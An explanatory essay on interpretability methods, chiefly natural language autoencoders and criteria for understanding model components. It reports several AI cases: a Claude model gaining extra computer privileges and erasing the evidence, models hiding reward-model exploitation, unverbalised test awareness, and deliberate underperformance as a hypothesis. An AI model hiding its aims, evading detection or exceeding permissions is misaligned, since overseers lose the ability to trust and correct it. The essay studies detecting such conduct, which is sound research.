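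The copies can't do this without training. The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation from a later layer as input, so the researchers gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, and the researchers acknowledge that its guesses introduce "unknown biases".

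The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation **h**, and each one earns the reward

r = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

where **ĥ** is the reconstructor's estimate. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that earn higher rewards, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from them. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Nothing in the reward depends on whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

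The researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing **h̄** would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from **h̄**, and the estimates have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

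### What NLAs have found

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can pick a rhyme before it starts writing the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, and the model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this with Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break contained many references to rabbits.

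They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some results were less coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

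Researchers can also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unverbalised evaluation awareness. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In the blackmail test mentioned earlier, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

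To measure this, the researchers had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from a transcript. They flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model believed it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

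These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the descriptions were independent, signs of awareness at only 0.6% of tokens would flag 26% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparisons but not for estimating how strongly the model believes anything.

Since nobody can look up what the model believed, they checked whether the measure changed when it should:

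- **Tests and ordinary use.** The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the NLA flagged 2, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers found a direction that separates prompts that mention a test from similar prompts that don't. In all six evaluations they tried, pushing the model's activations along this direction raised the measure, and pushing them the other way lowered it.
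- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The measure did worse in the blackmail test, where the model mentioned the test more often than the NLA flagged it.

The last major result is from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a made-up academic paper. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the resulting odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA. When it didn't, it succeeded in under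 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The researchers trained the NLA on general text that didn't include the made-up paper. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so some mentions of reward models could have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the activation. An NLA for a later layer described some of the odd behaviours but never mentioned reward models.

### Identifying and characterising

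Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as a test of explanations. They imagine a description with two clauses. According to the first, a state is active on such words as "sorry" and "unfortunately". According to the second, the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first clause *identifies* the state by indicating which one it is. The second *characterises* it by making a claim about what it does. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

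1. A description gets a good score if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To do that, the reconstructor has to work out which activation the description refers to. It doesn't have to know what the activation does.
3. An identifying clause may therefore be enough. "Sorry" and "unfortunately" might already lead the reconstructor to the right place.
4. If the characterising clause adds nothing, someone could delete it without changing the score. If it does change the estimate, the score depends on whether the new estimate is closer to the original, and not on whether the clause is true.
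5. A false clause, such as one about the model estimating the reader's social class, can therefore score as well as a true one if it leads to the same place.
6. So a good score supports what a description says about which state is active, but not what it says about the state's role.

The second premise matters most. To see why we should accept it, suppose someone replaced all the layers of the model after the one the NLA reads. The activation and the score of every description would stay the same, but the activation could now have completely different effects. Since these effects can change while the score stays fixed, the score can't measure them.

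Real descriptions are harder to divide into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterise it. "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" both helps to identify the activation and makes a claim about its role. But the argument doesn't depend on separate clauses, because a single phrase can identify an activation but fail to characterise it.

### Reconstruction and intervention

Šekrst and Geld compare this test with an intervention from Lindsey and colleagues' work, described earlier, on how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey's team built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the original model's neurons, and traced which features affected which others. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

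They then tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

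This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong. If the Texas features had accompanied the answer without contributing to it, the swap would probably not have produced the capital of California.

Two phrases could describe the model's internal state in the middle of this process: "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases have in common and so would give them the same score. They admit that a real activation contains more than Texas, so a real reconstructor would treat the phrases differently.

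They explain this with two distinctions from the philosophy of language. Gottlob Frege separated an expression's *reference*, the thing it picks out, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. The two phrases for Texas have the same reference but different senses. Saul Kripke added that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving the word's meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre, but "metre" never meant "as long as that stick". Similarly, we can use an NLA's description to fix which activation we mean without learning what that activation does.

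Interventions have limits too. The features in the Dallas study belong to the replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. Some of an intervention's effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers carry it out, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Their tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Šekrst and Geld accept these limits and treat intervention as the best standard available.

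### False descriptions with good scores

The argument shows that a false description *could* score well. Some experiments on smaller models suggest that this does happen.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer of 2026, researchers trained NLAs for Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B. For one NLA's warm start, they had Claude write false statements instead of its best guesses. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the ordinary NLA, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% just after the warm start.

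A likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph of the description, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a few correct words may account for most of the score, much like the identifying clause in the "sorry" example.

The same project found that training can remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description in the warm start, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Descriptions have a limited length, so the verbaliser does better when it uses the space for text that helps the reconstructor. This suggests that clauses that add nothing should become rare, but not that the remaining clauses are true.

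In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims from an NLA for a Qwen model by replacing each with a false alternative. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher, because in a separate check the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the share would still be only about 7%.

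Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial data, where the contents of each activation were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to use some false wording as a kind of private code. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of this wording that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely. But these changes preserve any false claims in the descriptions, so the test can't rule out that the reconstructor relies on them.

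The Qwen results may not apply to larger models. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLAs. The more truthful NLA therefore had worse reconstructions, which fits the view that reconstruction quality and truthfulness are different.

### Replies to the argument

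Anthropic's researchers did not treat a good score as proof. They warn that descriptions contain invented details, and they recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens, then confirming them by other means. This approach worked when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, which would explain the behaviour.

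Šekrst and Geld agree with the advice but argue that it is least useful in the cases where people most need it. For the Russian answers, there was training data to inspect, but there may be nothing comparable for a hidden aim or a model's belief that it is being tested. They also complain that the announcement, with its subtitle about turning "Claude's thoughts into text", encourages readers to treat descriptions as testimony. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report that Opus could guess from a description of the behaviour alone the cause in every published case study they examined.

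A stronger reply is that editing a description changes what the model does. In the mouse example, though, adding the idea of a mouse might make the model write "mouse" whatever the original state did. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, without mentioning odd numbers in the edit, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction.

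Šekrst and Geld answer that the words lead to a region of activation space that affects the choice, but that this doesn't settle what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. The steering might instead work like a new instruction that even numbers are bad. Applying the same steering to a prompt that never mentions rewards would test this. If even numbers became rarer there too, the steering result would be weak evidence about the original state. The behaviour was also brittle, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

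The evidence here came from steering, not the reconstruction score. The experiment is a good argument for using NLAs to design interventions, which Šekrst and Geld also recommend.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. If this held for all claims, the score would be at least a rough guide to truth.

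But the test covered only claims about the input text, and the results were noisy. Removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic. True claims about a text are usually close to its topic, so removing them would do harm for that reason alone. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although a reward that favoured truth should have reduced it.

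They raise a similar objection to the checks on evaluation awareness. The checks suggest that *some* state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that represents artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark could respond in the same way. The checks therefore don't establish that the state is the model's belief that it is in a test. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a broader worry that a verbaliser may reconstruct the input text from the activation and then describe that text rather than anything specific to the model.

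### Tests of causal claims

Two studies have tested more directly whether NLAs help explain behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected cases where a model did something unexpected, then changed the prompt to find out why. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

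They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Its predictions didn't improve with access to an NLA, SAE features, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. This roughly fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, though single activations may not contain the relevant information.

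In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had more success using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to recover facts than to identify causes. Qwen3 8B was usually better at guessing when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language, from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. So NLAs can bring out information that a model has trouble reporting.

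To test a causal question, they marked a wrong answer as correct, then removed the mark to see whether the model's answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had changed the answer. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. On some other tasks, including estimating the dates of books, scores fell with further training even as reconstruction improved. A short final stage that rewarded true claims reduced false statements about the text but didn't clearly help with the misleading marks.

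### Conditions for accepting a description

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for treating an NLA's description as evidence.

*Independence* requires a check that could show the description to be wrong, and that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. One suggested check is to edit the characterising clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. A description gets credit in proportion to how many of these predictions are correct.

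*Reference* requires the description to be about the state, not merely caused by it. The verbaliser's prompt, the guesses from the warm start and the style penalty all affect what it writes. A state may also fit several descriptions equally well, which is the disjunction problem from the previous section. Šekrst and Geld want identifying claims and characterising claims put in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the score supports.

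*Stakes* requires more checking when a mistake would do more harm. A description that only suggests where to look next might need no more than a published error rate, but one used in a safety audit should first pass an intervention test. *Stakes* would also assume that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, this would mean assuming that at least 36% of even the broadest claims are wrong. This is a cautious rule, because nobody knows whether the two error rates are similar.

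### Hidden aims

These conditions are hardest to meet for hidden aims. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions portrayed the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows that the model removed the evidence, but it contains no independent record of why.

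Šekrst and Geld conclude that verification is unavailable in such cases. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can intervene without a record of the model's aim. They could run the task again and tell the model that nobody will inspect the computer. The model should then clean up less often if it was avoiding detection, but just as often if it was only being tidy. They could also suppress the state that the NLA described and see whether the model stops removing evidence but still deletes ordinary temporary files.

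Such tests can satisfy the independence condition at least partly, but they have limits. A model that suspects it is being tested may not believe it is unobserved. Some aims might affect behaviour only in situations that researchers can't safely create. Several descriptions may also make the same predictions in every test that researchers think to run, which leaves the reference condition only partly met.

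The stakes condition requires an error rate, and researchers can measure one for hidden aims only by planting the aims or secrets themselves. In one such test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word with those of the original models. An NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the trained models. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that planted secrets are unusually easy to notice because they appear as ideas absent from the prompt. An aim that developed during ordinary training might not stand out like this, so the success rate on planted aims may overstate how often the method would find one.

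Even at the success rate in Anthropic's auditing game, a failed search would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an aim, and an auditor with an NLA finds a real one in 15% of attempts and never raises a false alarm. One failed attempt would lower the probability only to about 8.6%. Ten failed attempts would lower it to about 2% if they were independent, but an NLA that reads the wrong layer could miss the same aim every time.

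## What counts as understanding a component

Anyone who tests a description of a feature also has to decide what would count as understanding it. Researchers have proposed at least five criteria. Someone who understands a component should be able to:

- predict when it will be active on new inputs
- predict what will change when someone intervenes on it
- rebuild it from their description, without copying it
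- describe its behaviour briefly
- explain its role in the model as a whole

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that is active on an exam question exactly when the model is about to answer it wrongly. This error detector has made no mistakes over a million questions. But the questions it flags have nothing obvious in common, and nobody can say what activates it. A real detector would make some mistakes, but imagining a perfect one rules them out as the reason for any failure to understand it.

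### Predicting activations and effects

Most of the label scores described earlier test the first criterion, prediction. How well someone can predict the error detector's output depends on what information they have. With access to the model, they can predict it perfectly by running the model on a new question and applying the detector's formula. By that standard, though, we already understand every SAE feature, since each has a formula. With only the question, they can do little better than guess. If they also see the model's answer and the correct one, the label "the answer is wrong" lets them predict the output perfectly. A judge who scored labels on such transcripts would give this label a perfect score, although nobody has learned how the detector works.

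Even good predictions of the detector's output from the question alone wouldn't settle whether we understand the detector. A second network might learn to make those predictions from the text, and nobody would be able to describe either one.

The intervention criterion concerns effects instead. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(original model) − M(model with S replaced)

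where M measures the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer. Replacing S means giving it a reference value, for instance its average. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. To test an account, researchers can check whether the effects it predicts correlate with the measured ones, and how far apart the two are on average. They need both figures. Predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with true effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but they are only half the right size.

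The error detector's perfect record is no evidence that it has any effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle doesn't bring rain. To test for an effect, researchers would have to suppress the detector and see whether the model's behavior changes. If the model then stopped writing "I'm not sure" in 900 of 1,000 cases, they could predict fairly well what suppressing the detector would do on the next question, and still have no idea what activates it.

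### The curve detectors

One of the most thorough attempts to understand a few neurons dates from 2020 and 2021. *Zoom In* (2020), the first in a series of articles, claimed that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. Some researchers doubted that neurons track properties anyone could name, so the team looked for a case that might persuade them. The team chose ten neurons in a middle layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle.

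The researchers first generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers also optimized for variety, so the neurons probably didn't respond as strongly to anything unrelated to curves.

Such images show only what happens at the extreme, so the researchers also examined ordinary photographs. The neuron they studied most closely was active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. When the neuron was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve. Weak activations were more mixed. But strong activations are so rare that most curves in the whole dataset seemed to occur where the neuron was weakly active or inactive. The team attributed this at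 least partly to labelling errors and chose not to report precision and sensitivity. When they weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

Many of the images that activated the neuron most were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To rule this out, researchers multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the neuron. This showed that the parts of the images that contributed to the neuron's activation were the curves. The method also revealed faint curves in some images that the person sorting them had marked as having none.

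The team drew curves with different radii and angles because photographs don't come with measurements of their curves. Some of these drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour made little difference. The neurons responded weakly to sharp corners, but more strongly as the team rounded the corners into arcs. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's response fell as the next one's rose, and together the ten neurons covered nearly every angle.

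They then worked out how the network computes all this. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine edges into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and simpler curves that lie along the arc. Roughly the same pattern of weights recurs at each angle, so anyone who understands one detector can work out the other nine by rotating it. Such repetition reduced the amount they had to explain by a factor of about 50.

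In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used their account of curve-detecting neurons to build a replacement by hand. They wrote a small program that set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the original weights. On drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the artificial neurons responded much like the originals.

This is strong evidence, because the new network would probably not have worked if the account had lacked an essential step. On its own, a successful replacement shows only that the account describes one way to detect curves, since two networks can compute similar responses differently. The earlier study of the original weights makes it much more likely that InceptionV1 also detects curves this way.

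Even so, a lot remained undescribed. The hand-built network handled colour and texture less well than the original. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved a natural neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers had several theories about why, but no clear favourite. They had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months.

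They also knew what a curve is, so they could draw new examples and vary one property at a time. Nobody could do this for the error detector. Copying its weights would reproduce it perfectly but takes no understanding, and nobody has a description from which to rebuild it.

### Description length

Fifty thousand weights that follow from a few rules are easier to understand than fifty thousand unrelated ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally, in *Evaluating Explanations*, that good explanations compress observations by using regularities in them. They cite the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who has defended a view of understanding as compression.

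They distinguish three ways to measure how simple an explanation is: the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down (its *description length*), and the length of the shortest program that would produce it. In an efficient code, something with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so common things take fewer bits to describe than rare ones.

SAEs usually rely on the count, but two different accounts of an activation can have equally few active features and the same reconstruction error. Consider three features in two dimensions:

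- feature 1 points along (1, 0)
- feature 2 points along (0, 1)
- feature 3 points along (−0.71, 0.71)

The activation (1, 1) can be written as feature 1 at strength 1 plus feature 2 at strength 1, or as feature 1 at strength 2 plus feature 3 at strength 1.41. Both accounts have two active features and no error. If feature 2 is labelled "prices" and feature 3 "apologies", the two accounts would give a reader very different ideas of the activation.

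The penalty on the sum of the strengths would break the tie, since the sums are 2 and 3.41. But researchers use that penalty largely because it is easier to optimise than a count, and Top-k SAEs don't need it.

A more principled way to choose between the two accounts is to prefer the one with the shorter description length. Suppose the dictionary has 32,768 features, so naming one takes 15 bits. The first account uses feature 1 at a strength near 1, which occurs in half of its activations (1 bit), and feature 2 at a strength near 1, which also occurs half the time (1 bit). It takes 15 + 1 + 15 + 1 = 32 bits. The second uses feature 1 at a strength near 2, which occurs in one of 16 activations (4 bits), and feature 3 at a strength near 1.41, which occurs a quarter of the time (2 bits). It takes 15 + 4 + 15 + 2 = 36 bits, so the first is better.

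Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that SAEs designed to minimise description length also avoid some unwanted splitting of features and give a reason for choosing one dictionary size over another. However, minimising description length can give a unique answer that is still wrong, because the number of bits depends on how often each strength occurs in the data. That frequency doesn't show whether the model's later layers use feature 2 or feature 3.

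Something like this tie occurs in a public SAE for Gemma 2. Two accounts of the same activation have nearly the same reconstruction, but the labels in one are all about symbols, while the other includes a label about expressing inability. However, the two features that differ between the accounts point in almost the same direction, so the disagreement may come more from poor labels than from the SAE.

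The error detector does well on compression. If it has 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, its formula takes 65,536 bits. A table of its readings on a million questions could take a million bits, about 15 times as many. But the formula works only on activations, which a model with billions of weights has to compute first. The detector's description is therefore short only if we take the model as given, and far longer if we have to describe the model too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by measuring description length relative to a background theory. Whether or not we count the model, the formula doesn't help a person see what the flagged questions have in common.

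### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much work an explanation saves in proving that a network performs well. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove this without running it on every input. The better they understand it, the shorter the proof should be, or the closer its guarantee should be to the network's real performance.

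Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copied whatever it attended to. This strategy was correct 99.92% of the time on average.

The table gives four of their 102 types of proof. "Operations" is the amount of arithmetic needed to compute the guarantee, and they use this amount as the length of the proof.

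| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Treat its pathways separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify attention, with a cheap error estimate | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

*Unexplained dimensions* are the numbers someone would still have to find by observation, assuming the explanation is right about the network's structure. Without an explanation, there are 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

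The second proof uses about four million times less arithmetic than the first because it checks only certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers. An attention head blends its inputs, so if the network is right on these sequences, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers.

The guarantees fall in the later rows because a proof must assume the worst about everything it leaves out. A figure of 70.2% is the accuracy that this much explanation can guarantee. It does not mean that the explanation is 70.2% correct, or that the networks make mistakes 29.8% of the time.

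Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on how large each number is. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better for networks where this assumption was more accurate. So the method can penalise an inaccurate simplification. But the relationship was loose, and even in the type of proof where it was clearest, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

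Small errors are a bigger problem. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, we could understand a network rather well and still have no short proof about it. We could also have a short proof without understanding the network, if a computer found one that no person could follow.

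Nobody can do better with the error detector than run the model on every question, which is feasible for a fixed exam but not for every question someone might ask. By this criterion, a perfect record on a million questions shows no understanding of the detector.

### Proofs built from features

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, researchers could derive such proofs from a learned dictionary. A crosscoder is like an SAE, except that it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. The paper uses one trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

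The proof would treat each feature as if it acted alone, then add up the effects. This introduces error when several features affect the same neuron, as features A and B did in the earlier example. The researchers derived a limit on that error, but for the whole model it was too loose to guarantee anything. Nobody has yet used the crosscoder to prove anything useful about even this small model.

But the error also measures how much the features leave unexplained. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution from features. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with a 25% larger reconstruction error.

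To test whether this affected the model's performance, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With the ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. With a moderate penalty, it preserved 63%, so "one feature at a time" describes that crosscoder fairly well but the ordinary one poorly.

The change barely affects label scores. Even with a stronger penalty, the labels had a sensitivity of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary crosscoder, and they excluded inactive examples about equally well. Someone who looked only at label scores would think the two dictionaries were equally well understood.

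### A place in the whole model

The last criterion is knowing which earlier components produce a feature, which later ones use it, and how this contributes to what the model does. For example, the two features for "green" in Anthropic's model have different roles, which their connections revealed. A list of a model's features may be a sensible place to start, but it is far from a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare making such a list to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or how they interact.

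Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants an account of a model to include *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We explain and predict what people do mainly through their beliefs, desires and other attitudes. We will probably need something similar for AI systems, which have models of the world and goals.
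2. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".
3. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either. A system that represents a war might believe that the war has happened, or it might have the war as a goal.
4. Researchers therefore need to find both the proposition and the system's attitude to it.

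The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time.

The error detector's readings, for example, would fit a model that has little confidence in its answers equally as well as one that gets questions wrong on purpose, perhaps to seem less capable. More readings could not distinguish the two, but an experiment might. If the model answered the flagged questions correctly once it had a reason to do well, that would be evidence that its earlier mistakes were deliberate.

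Attitudes can also be inactive. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a network would store such beliefs in its weights. A complete record of the network's activations would then omit most of its beliefs.

One objection is that belief and desire are rough terms from everyday psychology and may not fit a neural network. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to refine them, and would allow "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

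The demand seems right for claims about what a model wants or believes, but too strong for claims about components in general. The curve detectors may represent that a curve is in a certain place, but calling this a belief would add little to what we know about them.

### Explanatory virtues

Since no single criterion is enough, some researchers combine several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria from the philosophy of science. They say a valid explanation must be about the model, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. Among valid explanations, they say we should prefer those with more *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

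Some of these are familiar, such as accuracy and consistency. Others need more explanation:

- *Precision* means ruling out many possible observations. This differs from the precision of a label.
- *Co-explanation* means accounting for observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together. The pair then has a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/4, a gain of one bit.
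- *Fruitfulness* means predicting observations that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
- *Nomologicity* means appealing to general laws.

An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes to it only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. This gives a possible answer to whether the imaginary feature from earlier stands for "Texas" or for "Texas, or Tulsa in certain passages". Suppose that the clause about Tulsa adds 30 bits of complexity and improves the fit by 3 bits for every Tulsa activation it predicts. With five such activations, the gain is only 15 bits, so "Texas" is better. With 100, it is 300 bits, and the longer label wins. The cost of the clause is fixed while the gain grows with the data, so any regular exception will eventually earn its place. The formula is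 useful for deciding how much detail the evidence supports, but it can't establish that Tulsa is a mistake.

The closest match to the error detector in their paper is the "straightforward explanation", a record of every calculation a network makes on an input. It counts as valid because it is perfectly accurate, traces every cause and makes testable predictions. But it is as complicated as the network itself, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. They conclude that it is not a good explanation, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

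This seems right, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that virtues can conflict and that researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity. They give exact formulas but graded existing methods on a three-level scale. Compact proofs scored well because they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues find such philosophical frameworks too conceptual and propose measurements instead. They recommend reporting results on all five dimensions below, so that researchers can't select only the favorable ones.

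| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the results survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Agreement between repeated runs |
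| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, or kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions |

*Specificity* has yet another meaning here, which is the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. An effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of two others gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If researchers instead tested 20 other behaviours and found an effect of 0.03 on each, the score would be 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The score therefore depends heavily on which behaviours they include.

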